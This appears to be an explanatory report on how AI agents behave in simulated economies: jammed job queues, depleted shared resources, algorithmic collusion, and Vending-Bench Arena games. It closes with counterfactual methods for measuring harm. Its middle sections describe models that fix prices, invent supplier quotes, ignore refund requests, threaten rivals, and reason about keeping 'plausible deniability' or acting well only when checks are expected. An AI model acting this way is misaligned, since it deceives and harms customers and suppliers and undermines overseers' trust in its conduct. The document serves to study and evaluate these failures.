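
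The researchers measured welfare on a scale from the worst possible total (0%) to the best (100%). When players shared a renewable resource, welfare settled at 91% in groups of four and 15% in groups of 64. In a public goods game, it settled at 65% and 4% for the same group sizes.

The formula explains only part of the gap. In the public goods game, a player who keeps a unit saves 1, and the group loses 2. The player's share of that loss is 0.5 in a group of four and 0.03 in a group of 64, so free riding is profitable in both. Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups do better because chance sometimes puts four cooperative players together, and these players earn enough for others to copy them. If half the population is cooperative, about one in sixteen groups of four will consist entirely of cooperators, but a group of 64 almost never will.

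The size of the effect depends on how strongly users favour successful peers, but larger groups carried the greater risk at every setting tested. The simulated users had no brand loyalty or switching costs, so real users would probably change more slowly.

### Congesting a shared service

A shared service, such as a website or a queue for computing time, usually recovers once overuse stops, but until then the overuse harms everyone. Willis and colleagues mention that programs collecting training data have knocked small code-hosting sites offline by sending too many requests.

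Suppose ten agents each send one request a second to a service that accepts one request a second, picked at random. Each agent gets a tenth of the capacity. If one of them sends thirty requests a second, its share rises to 30/39, or 77%, and the others get under 3% each. Once all ten send thirty, each is back to a tenth, and the service has thirty times as many requests to sort through. No agent can go back to one request a second alone without its share falling to 1/271, or about 0.4%.

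Anthropic saw this kind of flood when it asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, the agents quickly set up background programs that requested a place in the queue 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117.

The low acceptance rate shows how much effort the agents wasted, but not how many jobs they lost. If the system had room for only 120 jobs, the flood reduced the group's output very little. If it could have handled thousands, the flood caused most of the lost output. A single run is also weak evidence of how often agents would behave this way.

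Anthropic attributes the episode mainly to conformity. Copies of one model tend to make the same decision in the same situation, so if one acts aggressively, the others probably will too. Incentives alone could lead a mixed group of agents to send just as many requests, but identical agents may reach that point faster. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on a protocol, but says the forum's success would depend on the agents' prompts and motivations. Each agent would still have a reason to break an agreement, for example by sending two requests a second instead of one.

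### Blocking a rival's supplies

Agents can also pass on costs by buying early. The best-known case, which long predates language-model agents, is the 2003 supply-chain game of the Trading Agent Competition, an annual contest for trading programs. Six agents bought components, assembled personal computers and sold them to customers over 220 simulated days.

Suppliers based their prices on how much of their production capacity was free. Components were therefore cheapest at the start of the first day, before anyone had ordered, and an agent could order enough for much of the game at that price. Each large order used up capacity, so later buyers faced higher prices and longer waits, but the first buyer paid nothing for the harm to them. When many agents did this, they also hurt themselves, because they had committed to components before knowing how many computers customers would want, and the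 resulting glut drove down the price of computers.

Michael Wellman and colleagues at the University of Michigan had entered an agent called Deep Maize. They thought the contest was heading for an equilibrium in which nobody made money. They had Deep Maize open with requests so large that a supplier that handled one first had little capacity left for anyone else.

In their later analysis, the blocking raised the six agents' total profits as well as Deep Maize's own, because it stopped the others from overbuying. So although it looks like sabotage, it wasn't exploitative among the six agents. Including the customers could change that conclusion, since they had presumably benefited from the glut.

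For the 2004 contest, the organisers changed the suppliers' pricing and introduced a charge for storing components and finished computers. Agents still placed huge orders on the first day, even after the organisers raised the storage charge fivefold partway through the tournament. Wellman's group later used simulated games to estimate how different charges would affect first-day orders, and concluded that no reasonable charge was likely to have prevented the huge orders.

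One likely reason is that the saving from an early order depends on what rivals do. If they have taken most of the capacity, an agent that waits will pay more for the rest. In the formula, b grows as more agents order early, so a charge that deters the first early buyer may be too small to deter the sixth.

### Fighting over a shared biosphere

The sustainability game, the board game described earlier, combines attack and depletion. Players own industry and armies and share a biosphere. Each turn, every block of polluting industry uses up one block of the biosphere, as does every military block that its owner can't offset with a block of green industry. If the biosphere runs out, everyone loses. Otherwise the game ends when one player has eliminated the rest or when several reach the final turn.

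An attacker needs a larger army than its target. If it has 5 military blocks and the target has 3, both lose 3, and the attacker uses its remaining 2 to seize up to 2 blocks of industry. The pair has destroyed 6 blocks to transfer at most 2. This is a clear loss for the two of them, but the other players may benefit, because those 6 blocks could have been using up the biosphere.

In *An LLM-enhanced Agent-Based Model of a Sustainability Game*, Bertolotti, Roman and colleagues had between 5 and 30 GPT-4o-mini agents play a version of the game in 2025 in which players could rebuild the biosphere with green industry. When the researchers assigned a mixture of seven strategies, agents told to ignore depletion and attack weaker neighbours lasted longest. Agents told to build green industry and fight only when certain of winning lasted the shortest time. But when every agent had the green instructions,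 several survived to the end in all 50 runs. The same strategy can therefore be the worst or the best for an agent, depending on what its neighbours do.

When agents had no assigned strategy, several survived in 38.8% of runs, and the biosphere collapsed in the rest. No agent ever eliminated all the others. Bertolotti and colleagues emphasise that unguided agents can find a balance with one another and with the environment, though most groups didn't. Surviving groups could forecast the biosphere about seven turns ahead on average, compared with three or four for groups that collapsed. The researchers also attribute survival to fewer links between players, but the surviving groups in these runs had slightly more.

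The 2026 study of the game, *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, gave twenty GPT-5-mini agents prompts that falsely said green industry could still restore the biosphere. The researchers then varied what the agents could see and say.

When agents could see their neighbours' resources, attacks almost tripled, yet the share of the biosphere left at the end rose from 3.5% to 22.6%. Letting them announce their next attack had a similar effect. The share of runs that ended in collapse fell from 40% to 7%, while the share of agents that survived fell from 65% to 35%. More of the biosphere may have survived partly because battles destroy armies, which use it up. A designer who measured only the state of the environment would rate these runs a success and overlook the eliminated agents.

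Without permission to lie, 44% of the announcements didn't match what the agent did next, and with permission 65% didn't. Most of the mismatches were threats that the agent didn't carry out or attacks on a different target. Promises of peace followed by an attack made up at most about 2% of announcements. The study counts every mismatch as a lie, but an agent might honestly announce an attack and then find that its target had grown too strong. The figures are therefore better evidence of unreliable announcements than of intent to deceive.

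When agents were shown how truthful their neighbours had been, the share of the biosphere that remained rose from 40% to 54% if lying was not permitted, and from 46% to 61% if it was. The overall rate of false announcements hardly changed. Information about reputation may have helped agents decide whom to believe without making them more honest.

Telling agents the current level of the biosphere did not reduce depletion in the study's results, although its summary says it did. When the biosphere started large, the share left at the end fell from 73% to 57% if agents knew the level, perhaps because they could see that it was safe to use more. When it started small, every run ended in collapse whether or not agents knew the level, though those who knew attacked one another less.

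The researchers also ran the game with agents that followed fixed rules. All agents in a run shared the same randomly chosen preferences for what to build and when to attack. For each experiment with language models, the researchers selected the 1% of fixed-rule runs that matched it most closely. These runs reproduced the broad course of resource use and the rate of attacks fairly well, and their agents' levels of aggression, caution and opportunism clustered around particular values.

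The fixed-rule agents could not reproduce how the language models responded to changes in the prompt, such as added announcements or reputations, because they had no way to read them. Even the close matches are limited evidence, since a search through enough random rules will usually find some that fit. A designer could use fixed-rule agents to estimate how long a biosphere lasts at a given level of aggression, but would have to run the language models to find out how a new communication channel changes that level.

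## Cartels, broken agreements and deception in simulated markets

The two drinks shops from the first section each earn $10 a day at $3.00 and $9 at $2.50, and a shop that cuts its price alone earns $18. If they compete every day instead of once, a shop that cuts its price gains $8 on the first day and then loses $1 a day for as long as the other shop keeps its own price down in reply. For an agent with discount factor β, keeping to $3.00 pays when

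10/(1 − β) ≥ 18 + 9β/(1 − β).

This gives β ≥ 8/9, or about 0.89. If the other shop takes two days to notice the cut, the cheat collects the extra $8 twice, and β must be at least 0.94. A known end date also weakens the agreement. Even an agent that values future profit as much as present profit will gain by cheating once fewer than eight days remain after the cut. If both shops expect this, neither has much reason to trust the other earlier.

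A stable cartel needs a target price, a way to check that its members are charging it, and a punishment that costs a cheater more than it gained. Every member still has a reason to cheat and to assure the others that it won't.

### Learning to collude

Pricing algorithms can learn to do all this without exchanging messages. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and colleagues had simple reinforcement learners compete over many rounds without telling them to cooperate. Each learner kept a table of estimated long-run profits for every price it could charge, given the prices in the previous round. After each round, it updated the estimate for the price it had just tried.

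Prices settled well above the competitive level. Two learners typically earned between 70% and 90% of the extra profit that a full cartel would make compared with the Nash equilibrium of a single round. Groups of three or four earned a smaller share, but still more than half.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, since a learner that has never discovered undercutting will also charge too much. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one of the trained learners to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and over the following rounds both prices rose to roughly their earlier levels. This punishment usually made the first cut unprofitable, so the learners had learned to enforce high prices as well as charge them. However, this took them hundreds of thousands of rounds, which would be centuries for a shop that changed its prices once a day.

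Language models collude much sooner. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had two GPT-4 agents set prices in a similar market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for itself to use in the next round. The researchers told the agents in the prompt to seek long-run profit and didn't mention collusion, but the agents charged more than the competitive price.

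How high the agents set their prices depended on the prompt's wording. One version included a warning against doing anything that would undermine profitability. Another included encouragement to experiment and a reminder that pricing below the competitor usually brings more sales. Prices were higher under the first version, and the agents that received it wrote more about avoiding a price war. Both instructions sound harmless, so a shop owner could write the first one in good faith and unknowingly become part of a cartel.

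Anthropic tested sellers that could also talk to each other. Between three and eight agents bought the same product at a wholesale price of 10, resold it and tried to maximise their own profits. When given a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

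When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but matching prices are weaker evidence than an agreed minimum, because sellers with identical costs also charge identical prices when they compete fully, here at or just above 10. A reader would need to know the price the agents settled on to tell collusion from competition, and Anthropic doesn't report it. Forcing one agent to cut its price, as Calvano and colleagues did in their experiment, would also help.

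Anthropic links this collusion to the same conformity it blames for the flooded job queues. Conformity can also break an agreement. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could communicate all settled on one strategy and then all defected at the same time, which ruined their total rewards.

Kushal Agrawal, Verona Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, studied a market where buyers and sellers both post offers. Sellers coordinated more when they could message one another, though the amount of coordination varied between models. Oversight and pressure from a superior also affected their behavior. A language model rated the logs for signs of coordination. Its ratings call for some caution because a seller can support high prices in its messages and then undercut everyone who believed it, so prices are better evidence of coordination than the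 conversation.

### The rules of Vending-Bench Arena

Vending-Bench Arena lets agents do all of these things over a much longer period. As in the single-player Vending-Bench 2, each agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year. The machines stand side by side on a busy tourist street in San Francisco, according to Inc. Russia, and customers almost always choose the cheapest option. TechFeed reports that the agents can email one another, trade goods and send money. They are prompted to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance.

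An agent can also report a rival to the management. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), every report received the same automatic reply, which acknowledged it and said that management might or might not act, but management never did. An agent that filed reports could therefore learn that they had no effect, whether they came from a victim or a cheat.

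Andon Labs states that all scoring is individual, so an agent's score is its own final balance. TechRepublic instead describes the goal as making more money than the other models, which would be a relative score. The agents' behaviour fits individual scoring, since a cartel that includes every competitor raises all their balances but gives none of them a lead, like the two-firm cartel described earlier.

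An agent in the single-player test can lie to suppliers and ignore customers who want refunds, but it has nobody to form a cartel with. Its final balance also can't measure how well the agent competes.

### From Opus 4.6 to Fable 5

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $8,018 over five single-player runs. In the Arena, it organised a price-fixing cartel and recruited all three of its competitors, according to a summary by Claude World. The price of bottled water rose to $3. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* quotes the model's output as "My pricing coordination worked!"

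Opus 4.6 also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it months later in the simulation. When rivals were desperate for stock, it sold them KitKats and Snickers at a considerable markup. Such a sale can leave both sides better off, because a rival with an empty machine earns nothing. Sending a rival to an expensive supplier is harder to defend, because it raises the rival's costs and benefits Opus only by weakening a competitor.

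The model also deceived its suppliers. It told one that it was a loyal customer who ordered more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone, and the claim got it a 40% price cut. It had actually been buying from others, and it placed only one more order with that supplier. It also cited quotes of $0.50 to $0.80 for chips, but those quotes appear nowhere in the simulation's data. In its year-end review, it listed refusing refunds among its successful strategies and estimated that this had saved hundreds of dollars.

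Opus 4.7 behaved similarly. It averaged $10,937 in the single-player test, compared with $7,524 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 earned more when the two met in the Arena. Andon Labs later noted that Opus 4.7 made up quotes when bargaining with suppliers, whereas GPT-5.5 cited real prices. Both models received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items, and GPT-5.5 paid them all while Opus 4.7 paid none. GPT-5.5 did, however, take part in price cartels.

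Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models, which had fixed prices, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Of these, Opus 4.8 engaged only in price-fixing, and did so less often.

Opus 4.8 could still be an enthusiastic member of a cartel. In one game, it considered whether another agent might report it for collusion, decided that the rules allowed price coordination, and agreed to take part. It then raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34% and later noted that "the collusion held perfectly." When a competitor cut its prices, Opus 4.8 warned that it and a third operator had far larger reserves and would outlast the competitor in a price war, then asked the competitor to raise its prices again.

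A threat like this can work even if a price war would hurt everyone. An operator with $5,000 can lose $50 a day for 100 days, while one with $500 would run out of money after ten. The poorer operator has to consider both what a war would cost and whether it would survive long enough to benefit.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 returned to deception, telling a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price when none had. It also planned to make a rival dependent on it for wholesale supplies so that it could dictate the rival's prices. In five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Fable 5 was the only model that proposed a cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never accepted one, despite its earlier conduct.

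In other business simulations that Andon Labs runs internally, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, this is only moderate evidence that the models differ. If they were equally prone to collude, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in ten.

Fable 5 may also have colluded more because it sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to suggest a deal. Email volume doesn't fully explain the difference, because the share of Fable 5's emails that concerned coordination was also more than twice Opus 4.8's.

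In one game, Fable 5 initially ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later, when it and a competitor called Owen were both losing money to rivals that kept undercutting them by a penny, it considered offering Owen a price agreement. It reasoned that it could call the deal "market stabilization" and keep "plausible deniability". A model that refuses to collude while it is profitable may therefore reconsider when its margins shrink, and a short test could miss this.

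### Opus 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3

In July 2026, Andon Labs put Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in the Arena together for six games. The agents knew the other operators were also AI models, but human pseudonyms hid which model was which.

Inc. Russia describes how the first cartel formed and failed. Sol proposed that nobody sell a bottle of water for less than $2.15, when the wholesale price was $1.50. The others agreed, and Sol immediately lowered its price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day Opus cut its price to $2.14 too. Sol then complained to management and demanded that it intervene, or fine or disqualify Opus, even though Sol had broken the agreement first.

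A rough calculation shows why undercutting by one cent was tempting. Suppose 30 people a day each buy a bottle from the cheapest machine, and split evenly between the machines when prices match.

| Prices | Sol's daily profit | Each rival's daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| All three charge $2.15 | $6.50 | $6.50 |
| Sol charges $2.14, the others $2.15 | $19.20 | $0 |
| All three charge $2.14 | $6.40 | $6.40 |

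Sol gains $12.70 on the day it cheats. If its rivals only match its price, Sol then loses just 10 cents a day, so it would take 127 days to lose what it gained. Matching wins back the rivals' customers but hardly punishes Sol. If all three dropped to $1.60 instead, each would earn $1 a day, and three days of that would make the cheating unprofitable. But the two rivals would give up just as much as Sol while the punishment lasted. They might also struggle to stop the price war, as the sellers in *Agent Bazaar* did.

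Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six games. It suggested dividing the products between the machines and setting minimum prices, while planning to undercut the others on the most profitable items. It broke eleven agreements in total, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi. It noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later made similar proposals.

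The number of broken agreements is a poor measure of harm, because a price cartel makes customers pay more and a member that breaks it brings the price back down. An agent that broke eleven cartels could have harmed its customers less than one that kept a single cartel going all year. The count does show that the agent's promises were unreliable, which would be a problem in any agreement that also benefited customers, such as a joint order to get a bulk discount.

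Opus 5 also went into the wholesale business. It offered competitors discounts on stock if they kept their retail prices at a level that suited Opus, and it threatened a price war if they refused. Suppose Opus can buy a drink for $1.00 and a rival's best alternative is $1.50. If Opus supplies the rival at $1.40, the rival saves 10 cents a drink and Opus earns 40 cents. Both gain from this ordinary trade, but the condition on retail prices hurts customers. The rival will accept the condition as long as the higher retail price reduces its profit by less than 10 cents a drink. If the rival stops looking for other suppliers, Opus can demand more, because refusing would leave the rival's machine empty.

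Opus 5 invented lower offers from other companies to get better prices from its suppliers. It did not lie directly to customers, according to Inc. Russia, but it deliberately ignored emails from people who were entitled to refunds. In one game, it reasoned that ignoring the emails would save money and tokens because there was no clear penalty. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds over the six games, while Sol paid $655.

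Sol finished first in the Arena with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi with about $3,200. Opus 5 also averaged $11,182 over five single-player runs, a figure that TechRepublic and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) mistakenly report as its Arena result. The error makes Opus 5, which broke the most agreements, look like the winner.

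### The September games

In September 2026, Andon Labs ran four Arena games with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7. None of the models colluded, but all three deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and rejected it every time.

In one single-player run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 a can for soda, and its supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. Opus 5.5 then told another supplier that it currently paid $1.00, and that supplier matched the price. The lie saved Opus 5.5 35 cents a can, or 26%, which came out of the new supplier's revenue.

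In another run, Opus 5.5 reduced all the prices it had actually paid by about a fifth and presented them as its former distributor's prices. It also claimed to have dealt with that distributor for months, when it had been about three weeks. It is very unlikely to have misremembered the figures, because every price was off by nearly the same proportion.

GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. It also kept goods it had never paid for and continued selling stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 misbehaved in more ways than the other two. It lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds, and wrote in its notes that concealing duplicate shipments was a standing policy.

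Opus 5 colluded in all six of its games, and Opus 5.5 in none of its four. A change in opponents may explain part of the difference, because Opus 5 had played against Sol, which proposed price agreements itself, and an agent has fewer chances to join a cartel when no other agent proposes one. The thirty recorded refusals are better evidence that Opus 5.5 itself had changed, since they show that it considered colluding and decided against it.

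### Does exploitation win?

If exploitation were the key to winning, the models that behaved worst should generally earn the most. The results don't follow that pattern.

| Model | Single-player average | Arena result |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Behind GPT-5.5, ahead of Opus 4.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Ahead of Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 |
| Opus 4.8 | Below the earlier Opus models | Behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, ahead of Fable 5 |
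| Fable 5 | Below Opus 4.7 | Behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | About $7,400, first of three |
| Opus 5 | $11,182 | About $7,000, second of three |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530, first of three |
| Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094, second of three |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930, third of three |

GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena while paying its customers' refunds and quoting real prices. Fable 5 proposed all the cartels in its games and still lost to both competitors. Grok 4.7 misbehaved in the most ways in September and finished last, though only by $164. GPT-6 Sol, however, lied and won three of its four games. GPT-6 Astra, which never lied, according to Andon Labs, had the highest single-player average, $15,515.

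Opus 4.8 is only weak evidence for the opposite view. It behaved better than Opus 4.7 and earned less, but most of its losses had little to do with honesty. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in a single run. It often left its machine mostly empty. In the Arena, it charged far more for a Coke than its competitors did and refused to lower the price even after sales stopped, citing "premium positioning".

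Opus 4.8 also had trouble keeping track of its business. It rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and collected a dozen overlapping notes. Andon Labs suspects the model was thinking too much. At its maximum effort setting, it used about five times as many reasoning tokens as at the next level down, so it had to compress its memory more often and forgot more. It earned much more at the lower setting, though still less than Opus 4.7.

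Bargaining is the only one of Opus 4.8's weaknesses that might result from its honesty. Opus 4.7 got suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, and it used invented quotes, which could explain some of the difference. But GPT-6 Astra earned a great deal without lying to anyone, so invented quotes can't be essential to high earnings.

Refusing refunds made little difference to the result. If Opus 5 had paid as much in refunds as Sol in the July games, it would have spent another $108 per game, about 1.5% of its final balance. Sol paid the larger amount and still finished about $400 ahead. But ignoring a refund email took little effort, and the score did not penalize it.

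The value of cartels is harder to estimate. Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5 in the single-player test, but its refusal to collude can't be the reason, because that test has no competitors. Every model with dollar figures for both tests in the table earned less in the Arena than alone, with a drop of 37% for Opus 5 and 12% for Opus 5.5. If anything, this suggests that Opus 5's constant dealing with rivals did not help it much, but the comparison is weak because the two models faced different opponents.

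Even the single-player ranking is uncertain. Opus 5's average was $245 higher than Opus 4.7's, but Andon Labs gives margins of error of $2,094 and $1,181. The models also differ in skill as well as conduct, so comparing them can't show how much a lie is worth. A better experiment would be to run one model many times and block its false quotes in half of the runs.

Exploitation can still be profitable for an individual agent. Opus 4.6 got a 40% discount by falsely claiming loyalty, which saved it money in the simulation. A weak business can profit from lying and still lose to a better, honest competitor.

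### Whether the models treat it as a game

Models in these tests often recognise that they are in a simulation. A model that cheats because it knows nobody will suffer might behave differently with real customers. Some evidence for this possibility comes from Fable 5, which reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway".

But the same awareness can make a model more cautious. Opus 4.8 sometimes speculated about what punishments the simulation might contain, and it rejected one cartel because it was "probably against the rules". Andon Labs concludes that the model avoided misconduct out of fear of the consequences. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had justified its honesty on ethical grounds. If Opus 4.8 behaved well because it expected to be checked, it might behave worse in a real business where it expected no checks.

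Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, accepts that the setting is artificial but doesn't think this justifies dismissing the results. According to Inc. Russia, he argues that people usually understand the difference between a game and real life, but nobody has shown that current models do. He adds that if agents come to run much of the economy, people will have to decide whether to trust systems that lied, colluded and made threats in a test. He puts the burden of proof on those who would deploy the models, which is reasonable for a safety test, but his argument doesn't show that the behaviour carries over to real businesses. Andon Labs regards the results more as individual observations than as a firm basis for ranking models by trustworthiness.

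Fable 5's refusals weaken the simplest version of the objection. It would lie to suppliers and fix prices, but it would not commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. The insurance company was no more real than the customers, so knowing about the simulation can't have removed all of the model's inhibitions. Andon Labs speculates that the model refuses acts that are easier to detect, since fraud is easier to spot than a quiet price agreement. Or its training may have covered insurance fraud more thoroughly than dishonest bargaining.

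The instruction to do whatever it takes may matter as much as the simulation. A model could read it as permission to cheat, and Fish and colleagues' experiment shows that much milder wording can change prices. But GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 competed under the same instruction, and one paid every refund while the other paid none.

In December 2025, Anthropic and the *Wall Street Journal* had one Claude agent run a real vending kiosk in the newspaper's offices and another act as its chief executive. The agents started with $1,000 and, as Futurism recounts, ruined the business by buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. The models that later formed cartels in the Arena were newer and far better at business, so the kiosk is weak evidence of how they would treat real customers.

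## Detecting exploitation in a simulation

A designer who controls the simulation can measure how one agent's conduct affected the others by replacing that agent, rerunning the same events and seeing who ends up better or worse off. The Vending-Bench results aren't enough to measure this effect.

### Replacing the suspect

Suppose an agent has an unusually high score and the designer suspects that others paid for it. The designer can check in four steps:

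1. Save the starting state, every agent's version and prompt, and the seed, which is the number from which the computer generates the run's random events.
2. Choose a baseline policy, an ordinary strategy that will take the suspect's place.
3. Rerun the same seeds with the baseline policy, leaving the other agents free to react to it.
4. Compare what everyone received in the two runs, and average over many seeds.

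The harm to any rival, customer or citizen is then

harm = outcome with the baseline policy − outcome with the suspect

where the outcome is a payoff for rivals and customers, and welfare for dependents. The suspect's strategy is exploitative if it earns a higher score than the baseline policy, harms somebody and doesn't raise the total.

In an example market, three firms earn 10 each under the baseline policy and their customers gain 10. The first firm could raise its profit to 14 in two ways.

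| What the first firm does | Its profit | Second firm | Third firm | Customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the baseline policy | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Dumps waste | 14 | 7 | 7 | 10 | 38 |
| Invents a cheaper process | 14 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 46 |

The rivals lose in both cases. Dumping gives the firm 4 and takes 6 from its rivals, so the total falls by 2 and the strategy is exploitative. The cheaper process gives its inventor 4 and takes 4 from the rivals, but customers gain 6, so the total rises by 6 and the strategy is ordinary competition. A designer who looked only at the firm's profit couldn't tell the two apart, and one who left customers out of the sum would wrongly condemn the cheaper process because the total would be zero.

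Totals and averages can also hide harm. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. A second cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, but the second kills one patient in ten who would have lived without it. Richens and colleagues therefore add up losses separately from gains, so that one person's gain can't cancel another's loss.

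*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also defines a harm rate, the share of individuals who do worse than they would have under the alternative. If a governor takes food from half its citizens and gives it to the other half, average welfare may not change, but the harm rate is 50%. A simulation can run the same citizen with and without the transfer, whereas nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment.

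### How the baseline changes the verdict

Suppose a governor in the two-territory game starves its people and dumps its waste. How much harm it has done depends on which governor the designer puts in its place for comparison.

| Baseline governor | Harm to its own people | Harm to the neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Feeds its people, does not dump | 10 | 3 |
| Does nothing, so buys no food and does not dump | 0 | 3 |
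| Feeds its people, dumps as everyone else does | 10 | 0 |

An inactive baseline can't detect neglect, and a baseline that copies common practice can't detect any harm that is common practice.

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) argue that many disputes about harm are really disputes about what to compare the outcome with. In one of their examples, an automated system overlooks an operable brain tumour and the patient dies. The family compares this with what a human doctor would probably have found. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy overall, so the fair comparison is with other outcomes the system could have produced. Both sides may agree on every fact. Beckers and colleagues' definition of harm leaves open the default, meaning the outcome used for comparison. They see this as an advantage because people then have to say which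 default they are using.

Researchers who try to stop AI systems from causing side effects face the same choice of baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compares three. The simplest is the starting state, but using it penalises the agent for changes it didn't cause, such as a drought. The second is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The third, which the study adopts, compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, and so avoids penalising the agent repeatedly for one act. In a simulated economy, this third baseline can miss serious harm that results from an earlier action. If a governor sells its stored grain in spring, it has no food left to give in winter, so letting people starve then looks harmless. The designer would have to detect the harm at the time of the sale.

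Removing the suspect is also a poor baseline in a competitive market. If the two other firms would earn 13 each without the first firm and 10 each with an honest one, even the honest firm appears to have harmed them by reducing their earnings by 3 each. A reasonable default is to replace the suspect with a competent agent that pursues the same score by means the designer accepts. The designer should choose the baseline before seeing the results, because someone with enough baselines to pick from can make almost any agent look innocent. If several baselines seem reasonable, the designer should preferably report the harm under each.

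### Making the two runs comparable

Reusing the seed removes much of the luck from a comparison. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) measured the benefit in a simulated economy with 100 households and a government that learned its own tax policy. It compared outcomes with and without a universal basic income, using 22 seeds. One outcome was the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one person has everything. When the government aimed at both growth and equality, the basic income lowered this coefficient by 0.039. With matched seeds, the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.052 to a fall of 0.027. Treating the same runs as unrelated widened it to between a fall of 0.097 and a rise of 0.018, too wide to show whether inequality fell or rose.

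The gain depends on how closely the paired outcomes move together. If their correlation is ρ and both vary by the same amount, a matched run is as informative as about 1/(1 − ρ) unmatched ones, or ten at ρ = 0.9. Sharma's measured correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, perhaps because each seed steered the government towards one of a few types of tax policy. Other simulations may gain much less. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) warns that shared seeds often produce little correlation in practice.

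Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, explain one reason. A program usually takes random numbers from a single list, in order. Suppose the suspect haggles with a supplier whose reply uses one random number, and the baseline policy doesn't haggle. Every later event in the baseline run then gets the number that the event before it got in the suspect's run. A customer who bought a drink in one run may stay at home in the other, even though the haggling had nothing to do with that customer. The averages are still correct, but the designer can no longer compare the same customer in both runs. Buffalo and colleagues propose calculating each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "customer 12, day 40", so that it stays the same whatever else happens.

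Language models also add randomness. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, notes that hosted models can give different answers to the same prompt even at the setting meant to make them predictable, because the answer depends slightly on how the provider's computers group requests. A model running alone on a local machine with a fixed seed gave identical answers when replayed. With hosted models, the designer has to run both versions many times and compare the spread of results. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for investigating failures among AI agents, lists what to save, including the model version, the sampling settings and every response from an outside tool.

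### Finding the decisive act and sharing the blame

Once the comparison shows harm, the designer may want to know which decision caused it. Shah's method goes back to one step, lets the agent decide again and runs the simulation forward many times. The decisive step is the last one at which a fresh decision still changes the outcome. In his example, a customer-support agent obeys a hidden instruction to give a refund. The decisive step is the one where the agent decides to give the refund, one step before it issues the money. Shah checked the method on small artificial cases where he had planted the cause, so its reliability over a year of simulated trading is unknown.

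Replacing one agent at a time can also misjudge how much harm each agent did when several are involved. Suppose two factories each release enough poison to kill all the fish in a lake, and the fish are worth 12. If the designer replaces either factory, the other still kills the fish, so each appears to have done no harm. *HANSARD* identifies this as a general weakness of removing agents one at a time. With a cartel, the designer counts the harm twice. If either of the two drinks shops went back to charging $2.50, every customer could buy at that price, so each shop appears responsible for the customers' entire loss.

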